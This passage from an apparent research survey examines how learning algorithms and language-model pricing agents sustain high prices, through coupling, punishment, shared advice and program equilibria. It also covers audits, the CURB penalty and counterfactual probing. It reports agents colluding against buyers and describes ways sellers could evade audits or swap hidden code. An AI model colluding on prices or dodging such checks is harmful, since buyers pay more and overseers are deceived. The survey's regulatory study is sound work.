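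More frequent experiments would keep both estimates up to date. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperative outcome exists only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 67 per cent when g is 1.8. At the 10 per cent rate used here, their formula implies that the programs prefer to invest about 99 per cent of the time, provided their initial estimates lead to this outcome. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates and adjust them in very small steps. If they start with different estimates, the estimates move chaotically, but simulated programs still cooperate for a similar share of the time.

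Banchio and Mantegazza count coupling as collusion because an outsider could not distinguish its results from those of a punishment scheme under imperfect monitoring. The usual economic definition excludes it because neither program predicts a punishment. The programs react to each other while they are learning, because investing is less profitable when the partner does not invest. But if an experimenter freezes the estimates and forces one program not to invest, the other does not change its behavior.

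Coupling disappears if a program updates all its estimates at the same rate. After each round, it calculates what the other action would have earned against the rival's actual choice and revises both estimates. Such a program learns to refuse to cooperate, whatever its opponents do. In one example, two sellers choose between prices of 0.5 and 2, and each earns 1 if both charge 2 but 0.625 if both charge 0.5. Programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged can settle on either outcome, while programs that update both estimates always end up at 0.5. Updating both requires knowing the demand curve and the rival's price, or getting equivalent feedback from the marketplace.

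### An optimiser facing a learner

In these cases at least one seller has misjudged its own interests. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high even if neither seller makes a mistake or builds a threat into its algorithm. One seller, the leader, uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much per period as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other, the follower, then optimises against that algorithm, and can do well by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution without ever responding to the leader.

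A constructed example shows how prices can stay high with no visible deviation. Two sellers, a leader and a follower, have no production costs, and a buyer takes the cheaper offer at any price up to 1. The follower randomises so that its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 to just below 1, and in 37 per cent of periods it charges exactly 1. A leader charging p sells with probability 0.37/p, so it earns 0.37 on average at every such price. If the follower charges 1 very slightly more often, the leader earns most just below 1 and learns to charge that. The follower then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, although competition would drive the price close to zero.

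Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence that the two sellers can obtain at least this share of monopoly revenue, but the shares they prove are smaller. They also show that if the leader's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret standard, pairing it with some fixed price distribution gives a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller can gain by switching algorithms alone. The arrangement depends on the sellers using different kinds of algorithms. When both use common no-regret algorithms in the simple market where the cheaper offer wins every sale, prices converge to the competitive level.

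Whether this equilibrium contains a threat depends on what counts as one. The leader observes the follower's prices and would learn to charge less if the follower constantly undercut it. That prospect makes the follower's restraint worthwhile. No one has programmed a punishment, but the high price still depends on the leader being able to see what the follower does.

Shared interests can also keep prices high. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) model a market maker and a trader who both hold the asset they trade. A higher price raises the value of both portfolios, so simple learning rules that maximise each player's own wealth lead to lasting overpricing. If the two hold none of the asset between them, they lose this shared interest and cannot sustain the overpricing.

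### Keeping partners together and prices hidden

In their September 2026 preprint, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao tested whether prices can rise when retaliation is impossible. They used the price-setting duopoly from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment, with 33 possible prices. Each agent combines a small language model and a Q-learning table, but the table's preferred action outweighs anything the language model can add, so Q-learning effectively sets the price.

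In each run, four agents traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds. The experimenters randomised whether agents kept the same partner throughout or were randomly re-paired about every 50 rounds, whether they saw their rival's last price, and whether they could send messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times. The messages made no difference, because a check found that agents wrote the same sentence whatever the market conditions. Agents that could not see their rival's last price therefore had nothing in their state that could reveal a price cut.

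Registered results come from tests the experimenters fixed before the first confirmatory run, and post hoc comparisons are ones they chose later. Exploratory results come from further experiments and analyses outside the confirmatory tests. All but one of the estimates below compare fixed partners with reshuffled ones, and the profit level is the profit gain Δ.

| Result | Status | Estimate (95% interval) |
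|---|---|---|
| Profit level, averaged over training | Registered, primary | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Punishment beyond an ordinary best reply | Registered, inconclusive | +1.48 (−1.50 to 4.75) |
| Change in Δ when trained partners meet a non-partner | Registered | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Profit level at the last checkpoint, rival hidden | Post hoc | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| Profit level at the last checkpoint, rival visible | Post hoc | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
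| Resting price, as a share of the range from competition to monopoly | Post hoc | +0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) |
| Profit level for a plain Q-learner, 25 further sets of runs | Exploratory | +0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) |

The primary result is solid for this market. All 20 pairs of runs favoured fixed partners, and the plain Q-learner reproduced the effect in all 25 further sets. The hidden-rival result is post hoc, but large and lasting. In exploratory runs of a million rounds with hidden rivals, plain Q-learners with fixed partners ended at a Δ of 0.68, while reshuffled ones ended slightly below the competitive level. With visible rivals, those with fixed partners ended at 0.89 and reshuffled ones at 0.67, so reshuffled agents also reached high prices, given enough time.

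The high prices that arise when agents cannot see their rivals' prices are mostly spurious. In a post hoc analysis, from 80 per cent of the starting points tried with fixed partners, an agent could have gained at once by cutting its price four steps on the price grid, and its rival would not have responded. However, hiding the rival's price also makes the table smaller, so comparing the hidden and visible cases does not isolate the effect of observation.

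### What a forced price cut reveals

The experiment also complicates the forced-deviation test that Calvano and colleagues used to look for punishment. When sellers compete on price and one cuts its price, a rival can earn more by charging somewhat less too, even if it considers only the current period. A rival that lowers its price after a forced cut may therefore simply be making its best reply, not punishing the cut.

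Arslan and colleagues measure a rival's response to a price cut by adding up, over 25 rounds, how many grid steps lower the rival's price is than it would have been without the cut. They then subtract the response of a hypothetical seller that makes the most profitable one-period reply to the same prices. In fixed pairs with visible prices and no messages, this subtraction reduced the score from 6.99 to 3.61. Among starting points from which the rival could detect the cut, ordinary best replies accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four visible-rival conditions. In the fourth, the best-reply response was larger than the rival's measured response.

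Agents recorded prices only in four broad bands, so a rival could not detect a cut that stayed within a band. The forced cut left the price in the same band in 43 per cent of cases, and the rival never responded to those cuts. When the cut moved the price to another band, the rival responded 95 per cent of the time. Subtracting the response expected of a best-replying seller can also remove too much, because a real punishment keeps the deviator's price low for longer and so increases that expected response. The registered test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the experimenters cared about, so it does not show that punishment was absent.

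The correction does not explain the results of the 2020 experiment either. Near the monopoly price in this market, a seller making its best reply to a rival's price cut lowers its own price by only about a third as much. Calvano and colleagues' programs answered small cuts with much larger ones, which ordinary best replies cannot explain.

### Was it coupling?

Spontaneous coupling could explain why fixed partners matter. Two programs that keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices, so their estimates can rise together. Arslan and colleagues chose this explanation after seeing four of the five sets of runs, then tested it with predictions they had recorded in advance. All the tests are exploratory.

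Some of the predictions were correct. With only two agents, reshuffling always returns the same partner, and the difference in profit disappeared (−0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02). It also disappeared, apart from a slight reversal, when the programs updated every price after each round. But those programs were predicted to settle near the competitive level, and they did not. Partners' tables grew more alike than those of other agents, as coupling implies, but with hidden rivals about half of this similarity also appeared between agents that had never met.

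A simpler explanation also fits much of the evidence. An agent that meets several partners may learn a best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of a single cooperative partner. Consistent with this, agents with about three permanent partners earned little more than fully reshuffled ones. Coupling remains plausible for these agents, but the experiment does not establish it.

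In another exploratory extension, Arslan and colleagues tested untrained language models. Each model received its last 30 rounds in a prompt and set prices for 500 rounds, with a partner that was either fixed or reshuffled every round. When the prompt omitted the rival's price, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family, reached an average Δ of 0.46 with a fixed partner and 0.08 with changing ones. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.73 and 0.19. Eight new sets of runs reproduced the smaller model's result.

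These models could still detect price cuts, because the prompt reported their own sales, from which they could calculate the rival's price exactly. About half of the smaller model's gap arose because reshuffling mixed several rivals, or older rounds, into its history. When the prompt included the rival's price, this model showed an effect in the first ten sets of runs but none in the next ten. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not their partners changed. The extension therefore suggests that repeated contact can affect prompted models, but it does not show that their prices rise when retaliation is impossible.

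### Looking for profit left untaken

A regulator that looks only for retaliation would miss the trained agents with hidden rivals. It could instead check whether a seller has been passing up profitable deviations. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed such an audit in 2024, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) developed it further.

The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price a seller has used, it calculates how much more the seller could have earned by charging a different price in the periods when it used that one, given what the rivals did. The seller passes if the average extra profit is close to zero. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's total profit with what it would have earned by charging a single price throughout.

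The weaker measure can overlook coordinated prices. Suppose two sellers without costs face one buyer per period, who pays up to 8 and chooses at random between equal offers. Over eight periods both sellers charge 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so each earns 10 on average. If one seller had instead charged a constant price, it would have sold once at just below 8, twice at just below 4, four times at just below 2, or eight times at just below 1. Any of these prices would have earned it slightly less than 8 in total, so it has no regret by the weaker measure. But it could have earned nearly 20 by slightly undercutting each price every time, so its calibrated regret is almost 10.

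Hartline and colleagues show that the gap also matters for learning algorithms. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates another, which uses a common type of learning algorithm, into charging high prices a substantial share of the time. Both sellers earn more than in competitive equilibrium and would pass a test of best-in-hindsight regret, and neither needs private information about demand.

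The auditor needs a record of the seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which its program chose each price, but not the program itself. Random variation in prices lets the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version required the program to try every price with some probability. The later version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices, so a seller passes only if its regret is low under every outcome consistent with the data.

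Applied to the sources of high prices above, the two tests give different results:

| Source of the high price | Test for retaliation | Calibrated-regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | Finds it, after allowing for best replies | Finds it |
| Spontaneous coupling | Misses it | Finds it |
| No-regret leader and unresponsive follower | Misses it | Flags only the follower |

Sellers that sustain a high price by punishment fail the audit because each passes up the one-period gain G, although a patient seller is right to do so. In the leader-and-follower example, the follower earns 0.37 but could earn nearly 1 by slightly undercutting the leader. The leader has no comparable gain if its algorithm meets the stricter standard. An audit of the leader alone would therefore find nothing wrong, so we can infer little about the market price unless both sellers pass.

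Colluding sellers can pass the audit if the regulator allows for costs that are too high. Regulators rarely know a seller's exact costs, so the proposal lets a seller pass if its prices look competitive for at least one cost within an allowed range. In the duopoly with outputs, producing 75 each is full collusion for firms with no costs, but it is the competitive outcome for firms with a cost of 75 per unit. Hartline and colleagues find the same problem with Q-learning programs, whose high prices fail the audit when the allowed costs are realistic but pass when the range extends far above the true cost. They conclude that regulators would have to investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.

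A seller can fail the audit without charging a high price, because one that charges too little by mistake also misses profit. In Arslan and colleagues' hidden-rival condition, a profitable price cut was available from 60 per cent of starting points even when partners were reshuffled and profits were much closer to the competitive level. The audit is better suited to enforcing a rule that sellers must use competently competitive algorithms, as its designers intend, than to proving collusion after the fact.

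### Penalising retaliation in the learning rule

Changing the learning rule could stop programs from learning to punish, whereas an audit acts after prices have risen. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes such a change, called CURB. It compares how often a program chooses each action after its rival has apparently deviated and after the rival has cooperated. The program's score is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, a program that charges a high price 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 10 per cent after a deviation, and a low price otherwise, scores 0.8. CURB subtracts a multiple of this score from the program's reward.

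The paper proves that, in a two-player game, if the penalty is large enough, no learned equilibrium uses the threat of punishment to support the price. According to the paper, two programs could still settle on the monopoly price while ignoring each other. CURB therefore adds what the paper calls belief injection. At regular intervals, the program receives an invented experience in which it deviates, earns the profit it would make against a cooperative rival, and faces no retaliation.

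In the price-setting duopoly, the penalty and belief injection together reduced Δ from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone reduced Δ only partly, and belief injection alone barely changed it. CURB also brought Δ close to zero with three firms and in a market where firms choose output, but both cases needed a stronger penalty.

The penalty cannot affect a program that never responds to its rival. Memoryless programs and agents that cannot see their rivals already score zero, however high their prices. Where the method does apply, it may discourage ordinary competition as well as punishment. If a rival's price cut makes a lower price more profitable, a seller that lowers its own price for that reason would also be penalized, because its behavior changed after a deviation.

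Belief injection is more likely to work against coupling. Two coupled programs return to high prices because their estimates of the value of undercutting fall once both undercut. Invented experiences of profitable undercutting would keep those estimates from falling and might keep the programs competing. The paper does not test this and leaves open whether its method would work where something other than punishment sustains high prices. The programs in its experiments could all see their rivals' actions, and CURB needs that information to recognise a deviation.

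A marketplace that assigns trading partners could reshuffle them instead, without access to anyone's algorithm. Arslan and colleagues' results suggest that this would work best where rivals' prices are hidden. Reshuffling is not an option for neighbouring petrol stations. The experiment also did not measure what reshuffling would make buyers and sellers lose if they benefit from dealing with the same partner.

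## Experiments with language-model pricing agents

Most experiments with language-model pricing agents use the price-setting duopoly from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study, where each unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.92. A pair of prompted language models can reach high prices within a few hundred periods, whereas that study's Q-learning programs needed several hundred thousand. But most experiments have measured little besides prices, and a high price is not enough to show that an agent would notice or punish a price cut.

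### Two prompts, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate GPT-4 agent set prices for each of two firms over 300 periods. Each period, the agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its own earlier notes. It also received its cost, but not the demand function. The prompt did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer.

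Fish and colleagues ran two prompts 21 times each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, while the other added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder. With the warning they were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt said in 20 out of 20 trials that undercutting sells more, so the reminder gave the model no new information. When an agent with the warning competed against one with the reminder, the one with the reminder charged less and earned more.

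The August 2026 version of the paper adds several tests to the original experiments from the winter of 2023–24. With the warning, the much newer GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average, giving a profit gain Δ of about 0.43. In another test, GPT-4 agents were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which left the average price almost unchanged at 1.69. Any discount factor below 1 fits that instruction, so this is a weak test of whether patience matters.

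The main results also held when demand was random, but this is only weak evidence that they would hold under noisy monitoring, because the shocks were small and the agents still saw each other's prices exactly.

### What a response to the last price shows

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by estimating how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the warning, an agent charged about 10 cents less for every dollar by which its rival's previous price was lower. With the reminder, the response was only 2 cents and barely distinguishable from zero. An agent's price also depended on its own previous price, so a price reduction faded over several periods. They consider this pattern consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

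A response this small would not deter a price cut. At the joint monopoly price, a seller gains most in a single period by cutting its price to about 1.66. If its rival responded as the regression suggests, the seller would later lose only about a third of that gain, even if future profits are not discounted. However, the regression covers only the price changes that agents happened to make, and agents might respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

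A positive response may also be an ordinary best reply rather than punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the same regression on an agent instructed to ignore future periods and found a response of 21 cents per dollar, twice GPT-4's.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether plans to avoid price wars raise prices. They reset their simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average than it had originally. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so the effect depended on what the sentence said, not just on erasing the notes. This is causal evidence that such plans affect prices, but it doesn't show that the rival would actually have started a price war.

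### One seller without its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues tested unequal monitoring directly, using agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompt set the discount factor δ at 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 periods in a row.

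| Pair of agents | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's price history | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% |

The threshold formula for imperfect detection implies a fall, as seen here from 22 to 7 per cent, but the design cannot show that weaker monitoring caused it. No condition hides prices from both agents, so monitoring is reduced only when information is also unequal. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, pairs of prompted models that kept the same partner still priced high when neither was given the other's price.

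Like those models, the agent without the price history could have inferred price cuts from its own sales. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60, the other's sales fall by a third.

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent apparently made no such inference. It chose 1.60 in the second round, noting that it had no data on its rival, and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55, close to the 1.53 that would have maximised its immediate profit. Prices in this run may have been low only because one agent stuck to a cautious early choice. An agent that ignored its rival but started at 1.90 might have kept prices high.

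Keppo and colleagues did not force any price cuts. Their evidence of concern about price wars comes from the models' written explanations, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not show how the agents coordinate. Their stopping rule does not distinguish collusion from competition, since two myopic agents satisfied it at the competitive price. The rule also ended runs with two patient agents after about 195 rounds on average, so we do not know how long the high prices would have lasted.

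A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, shows that a lower price does not necessarily mean weaker collusion. Two patient agents with equal data charged 2.31, well above the joint monopoly price, and unequal data lowered the average to 2.09. If both agents charged those averages, the lower price would have raised their profit gain Δ from about 0.14 to 0.83, because it is much closer to the price that maximises joint profit. Two myopic agents charged only 1.05, although the competitive price would have earned them about ten times as much. When Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to avoid collusion, prices also fell almost to cost. GPT-5-mini's prices therefore followed the wording of the prompt more closely than profit.

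*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also varied what agents see, including in a market where the cheaper seller wins every sale. Agents that set a price each period from a raw history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices for 25 periods at a time, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of monitoring.

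Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that did not. The agent with the price data set a high price, and the other learned to charge somewhat less and win the sales. Occasionally, the first agent briefly lowered its price to win back some sales or returned to the highest price allowed. The agent with less information did most of the undercutting, whereas in Keppo and colleagues' example the agent with more information did. Unequal monitoring therefore has no single predictable effect on language-model agents.

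### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers, all of which saw one another's prices. They report that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All these percentages are measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The next table shows the increases recalculated from the paper's demand function.

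| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Competitive price | Recalculated rise | Joint monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Five sellers therefore priced well above the competitive level. The 15 per cent figure is an underestimate because the 1.51 average includes only the lowest final price from each run. Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two sellers did, but remained further from the joint monopoly price.

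With either benchmark, prices were higher with three sellers than with two. The joint monopoly price is slightly higher with three sellers, but that explains only part of the difference, since the three reached it and the two did not. Repeated-game theory does not explain the rest, because an extra firm makes collusion harder to sustain. The models may have settled on 2.00 because it is a round number and exactly twice the cost.

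When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should leave relative prices unchanged, the relative price level moved in six of the seven open-model set-ups they tested. This gives some reason to suspect that the agents in the three-seller runs were tracking a round number rather than the monopoly price. Repeating those runs with all money amounts multiplied by 1.3 would help show which they were tracking.

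Adding sellers also slowed convergence, which took about 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. Five sellers never met the convergence criterion within 1,000 rounds. But the criterion is harder to meet with more sellers, because it requires the highest and lowest prices to stay within 5 per cent of each other.

Prices also depended on the kind of opponent. A patient language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a common price, and the lower of their final prices was 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one priced 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as two large models did.

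Differences between model families can be even larger. In the two-seller markets of *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically priced above the monopoly level, while Llama-3.1 8B priced below cost in most runs under one of the two prompts.

### Which strategies sellers would choose

Experimenters decide which agents meet in these studies, but real sellers would choose their own software. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether sellers would choose collusive strategies when playing an unfamiliar opponent for a limited number of rounds. In their "meta-game", a seller chooses a type of pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it during play.

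Luo and colleagues classify policies by how well they do both with their training partner and against an opponent that plays its best reply. A policy that always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner but is easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, does well in both cases, because a patient opponent's best reply is to cooperate. They simulate the strategies against one another and look for equilibria in the sellers' choices.

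One study compared Q-learning, language models and UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours actions it has rarely tried. When costs were equal, each kind of algorithm had at least one collusive equilibrium. Q-learners colluded less when the game was shorter or when they started with pessimistic estimates, and much less when costs were unequal. UCB strategies colluded more overall, but their policies were often easy to exploit, and a form of Q-learning was a best reply to most of them.

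The language-model agents entered the game with a history of earlier play. Those with a more collusive history tended to keep colluding, or to resume colluding after a rival exploited them. Resuming collusion can restore high prices, but it deters exploitation only if the exploiter first loses enough to outweigh the gain.

Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their pretrained pairs. Their equilibria do not require threats, because equilibrium here means only that no agent gains by switching to another strategy on the list. A price cut outside the listed strategies could still be profitable.

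### Forcing a price cut

*EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish and colleagues, includes a test of whether language models collude or compete, but it measures collusion only by the price level. Tran and Yu instead measure how agents respond to a rival's forced price cut. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and random seeds. In the copy, they make one agent cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, then compare its rival's next price in the two versions.

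Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. If its rival matches the full cut in the next period, the response is 1. An ordinary best reply would be about 0.37, so a response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that.

The deviator's profit does not reliably show which kind of rival it faces. In this example, the price cut raises its profit by 12 per cent for one period. If it then returns to 1.81 while its rival matches the cut by charging 1.63, it loses 30 per cent of a period's profit, so matching punishes the cut. But if the rival has a response of 0.37, the deviator loses 11 per cent, which nearly cancels the gain even though the rival does not intend to punish it.

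Tran and Yu classify only GPT-5.2 as punishing among the prompted pricing agents that were not instructed to punish. With Fish and colleagues' prompt, its response to a forced price cut was 1.01, and a version told to consider only the current period did not show this response. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, charged well above the monopoly price but followed a forced cut by only 0.09.

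Some deviations may be profitable even when a rival responds strongly to a forced price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* repeated the forced-cut test on 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learning programs. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, but in 1,023 pairs at least one program could have earned more by switching to its best reply.

Tran and Yu also show that identical prices can result from different behaviour. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against scripted rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never to punish. It learned to match price cuts when trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it.

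Each trained model then played against a copy of itself. In both cases, the copies charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the copies that had learned to match prices responded to a forced price cut. Even among these pairs, a 10 per cent cut was unprofitable in only four of nine runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

All these pricing agents could see a rival's price cut directly. Tran and Yu tested a harder case in a simulated financial market, instructing Qwen3-8B to punish aggressive trading. When the model could see its rival's orders, it responded clearly to a forced deviation. When it could see only the total order flow, which included random orders from other traders, its response was indistinguishable from zero. Tran and Yu concluded that it reacted to false alarms.

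The evidence therefore suggests that most language-model pricing agents merely set high prices. GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts that appear in its prompt, but none of these experiments forces a cut that the other agent must infer from its own sales. A test that did this, hiding each agent's prices from the other, would show whether agents can detect deviations as well as respond to them.

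## What opaque internal states change

An observer might see an agent's actions, its policy or its stated reasoning. The actions are the prices and output levels it chooses. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does, including what it would do in situations that have never come up. The stated reasoning is the text a language model writes before it answers (often called its chain of thought) and any notes it keeps.

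The punishments that sustain collusion in a repeated game require only evidence of what players did, such as the market price. A firm can start a price war after a low price without knowing why its rival produced more or what kind of software chose the output. Agents that cannot inspect each other can therefore still deter deviations, as human managers can. Access to a rival's policy would make a bigger difference, because players could then cooperate even in a game played only once.

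### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing their own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative program back to McAfee in 1984.

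Suppose the duopolists meet only once and can produce either 75 or 100. Each submits a program that produces 75 if the rival's code is identical to its own, and 100 otherwise. Two copies earn 11,250 each. A firm that submits any other program faces an output of 100 and can earn at most 10,000, so neither firm gains by switching. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the rival's program detects the different code before either firm produces anything, whereas in the repeated game a deviator collects a gain of 1,250 before its rival can respond. Noise in the price doesn't matter either, so the firms lose no profit to false alarms.

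The program has to compare its rival's code with its own, but nobody needs to give it a copy of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that a programmer can write code that reproduces its own text.

According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, using programs that compare code in this way. Such comparisons are fragile because programs that would otherwise behave identically defect against each other if one firm writes its program in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Firms would have to settle on the exact text in advance, which would look very much like an agreement.

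Later programs examine what the opponent's code does instead of how it is written. DupocBot, for example, defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than some limit k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because each copy's move seems to depend on the other's.

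Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The proof system can prove that if C has a short enough proof, then C is true, because the program would find that proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such an implication for a statement can also prove the statement. A version of the theorem for limited proof lengths implies that both copies find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this result with a computer proof checker in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

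Another approach is simulation. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that averages 20 programs, until one cooperates unconditionally and the others copy it. In the duopoly, a firm that always produced 100 against this program would earn 10,125 on average, less than the 11,250 it would earn by cooperating. With three firms, the chain may never end, because each simulation starts nearly two more on average.

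### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

The theory assumes that each player runs the program its rivals read. In a market, a firm could publish the matching program but run another that produces 100. Its rival would read the published code and produce 75, and the first firm would earn 12,500.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. In their model, each program receives only partial information about its opponent's program. If each player can always substitute a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent, program equilibria without randomisation can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary one-shot game. The result resembles Lehrer's work on indistinguishable actions, with policies in place of actions. So if firms can swap their code undetected, reading each other's code does not help them collude in a single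 encounter, and both produce 100.

Experiments on partial transparency used a library of eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. With full transparency, the equilibria ranged from complete cooperation to complete defection, but simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common always ended in complete cooperation. Except in narrow ranges at low transparency, greater transparency increased both the most cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount the populations reached. The figures depend on the library, and with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached complete cooperation under full transparency.

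An outside body could close the gap by holding both firms' programs and running them itself. But by setting up such a body, the firms would create an enforcer, and tacit collusion operates without one. For a language-model agent, the body would have to control the prompt, the notes and the surrounding software as well as the network.

Testing an agent's behaviour partly substitutes for reading its policy. A test shows how the agent responds to the inputs used, but doesn't guarantee how it will respond to others. Firms in a repeated market have a safeguard that the one-shot program game lacks, because a hidden policy change that raises output will eventually show up in the price.

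### Facing an opaque rival

When a provider silently updates a language model, the new version may charge the same prices as the old one but no longer punish price cuts. In the duopoly with perfect monitoring and δ = 0.95, a rival profits on average from cutting its price to test the threat of punishment once the chance that the threat has gone exceeds about 44 per cent. Suppose each update has a 10 per cent chance of removing the threat permanently, and no price cut has occurred to show whether it is still there. The chance that it has gone is 41 per cent after five updates and 47 per cent after six, so a rival that counts the updates would test it after the sixth. A rival that did not know about the updates might keep its price high even after the threat had gone.

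Even if an agent is never updated, its punishment rule goes untested as long as it deters rivals from cutting prices. A Q-learning program has at least been exposed to many price cuts during training, whereas a prompted model may never have seen one in its current market. The firm that runs it may not know how it would respond either. That firm can test a copy of the agent with an invented price cut, much as Tran and Yu did. A rival that rents the same model can run the same test on its own copy, but the result may be wrong without the other firm's prompt and notes. *Faithful yet Collusive* proposes that outside overseers use a similar method, which it calls counterfactual probing, to check whether an agent's stated reasoning also holds for rival actions that have not occurred.

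When an agent's rival unexpectedly produces 100 instead of 75, the agent has to judge whether the output is an error, an experiment or a deliberate deviation. Suppose errors and experiments together lead to an output of 100 in 5 per cent of periods, and the agent initially sees a 1 per cent chance that its rival has switched to producing 100 every period. One output of 100 raises that chance to 17 per cent, and a second in a row raises it to 80 per cent.

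Waiting for the second high output would make the firm more certain, but it would also leave isolated deviations unpunished. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms may have to punish some actions they believe are accidents. If each firm produces 100 by accident in 5 per cent of periods and the punishment after any such output hurts both, the false-alarm formula gives a loss of about 135 per period, or 1.2 per cent of the collusive profit. A firm that could read its rival's policy would avoid this loss, because it could see whether the program was only exploring. The firms could also avoid it by shifting sales from the firm that produced too much to the other, provided the record shows which firm that was. Opacity is therefore a fairly small obstacle for firms with exact records.

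### One model advising both sellers

Rivals that use the same model may charge high prices together without observing each other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that follow a shared model's advice to charge either a high or a low price. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like Banchio and Mantegazza's. In one example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5.

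In each round, the model advising the two sellers is in a hidden high-price or low-price mode. Its propensity is the probability that it is in the high-price mode. Each seller's advice independently matches the mode with a probability that Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The provider periodically retrains the model, raising the propensity if sellers earned more after high-price advice than after low-price advice.

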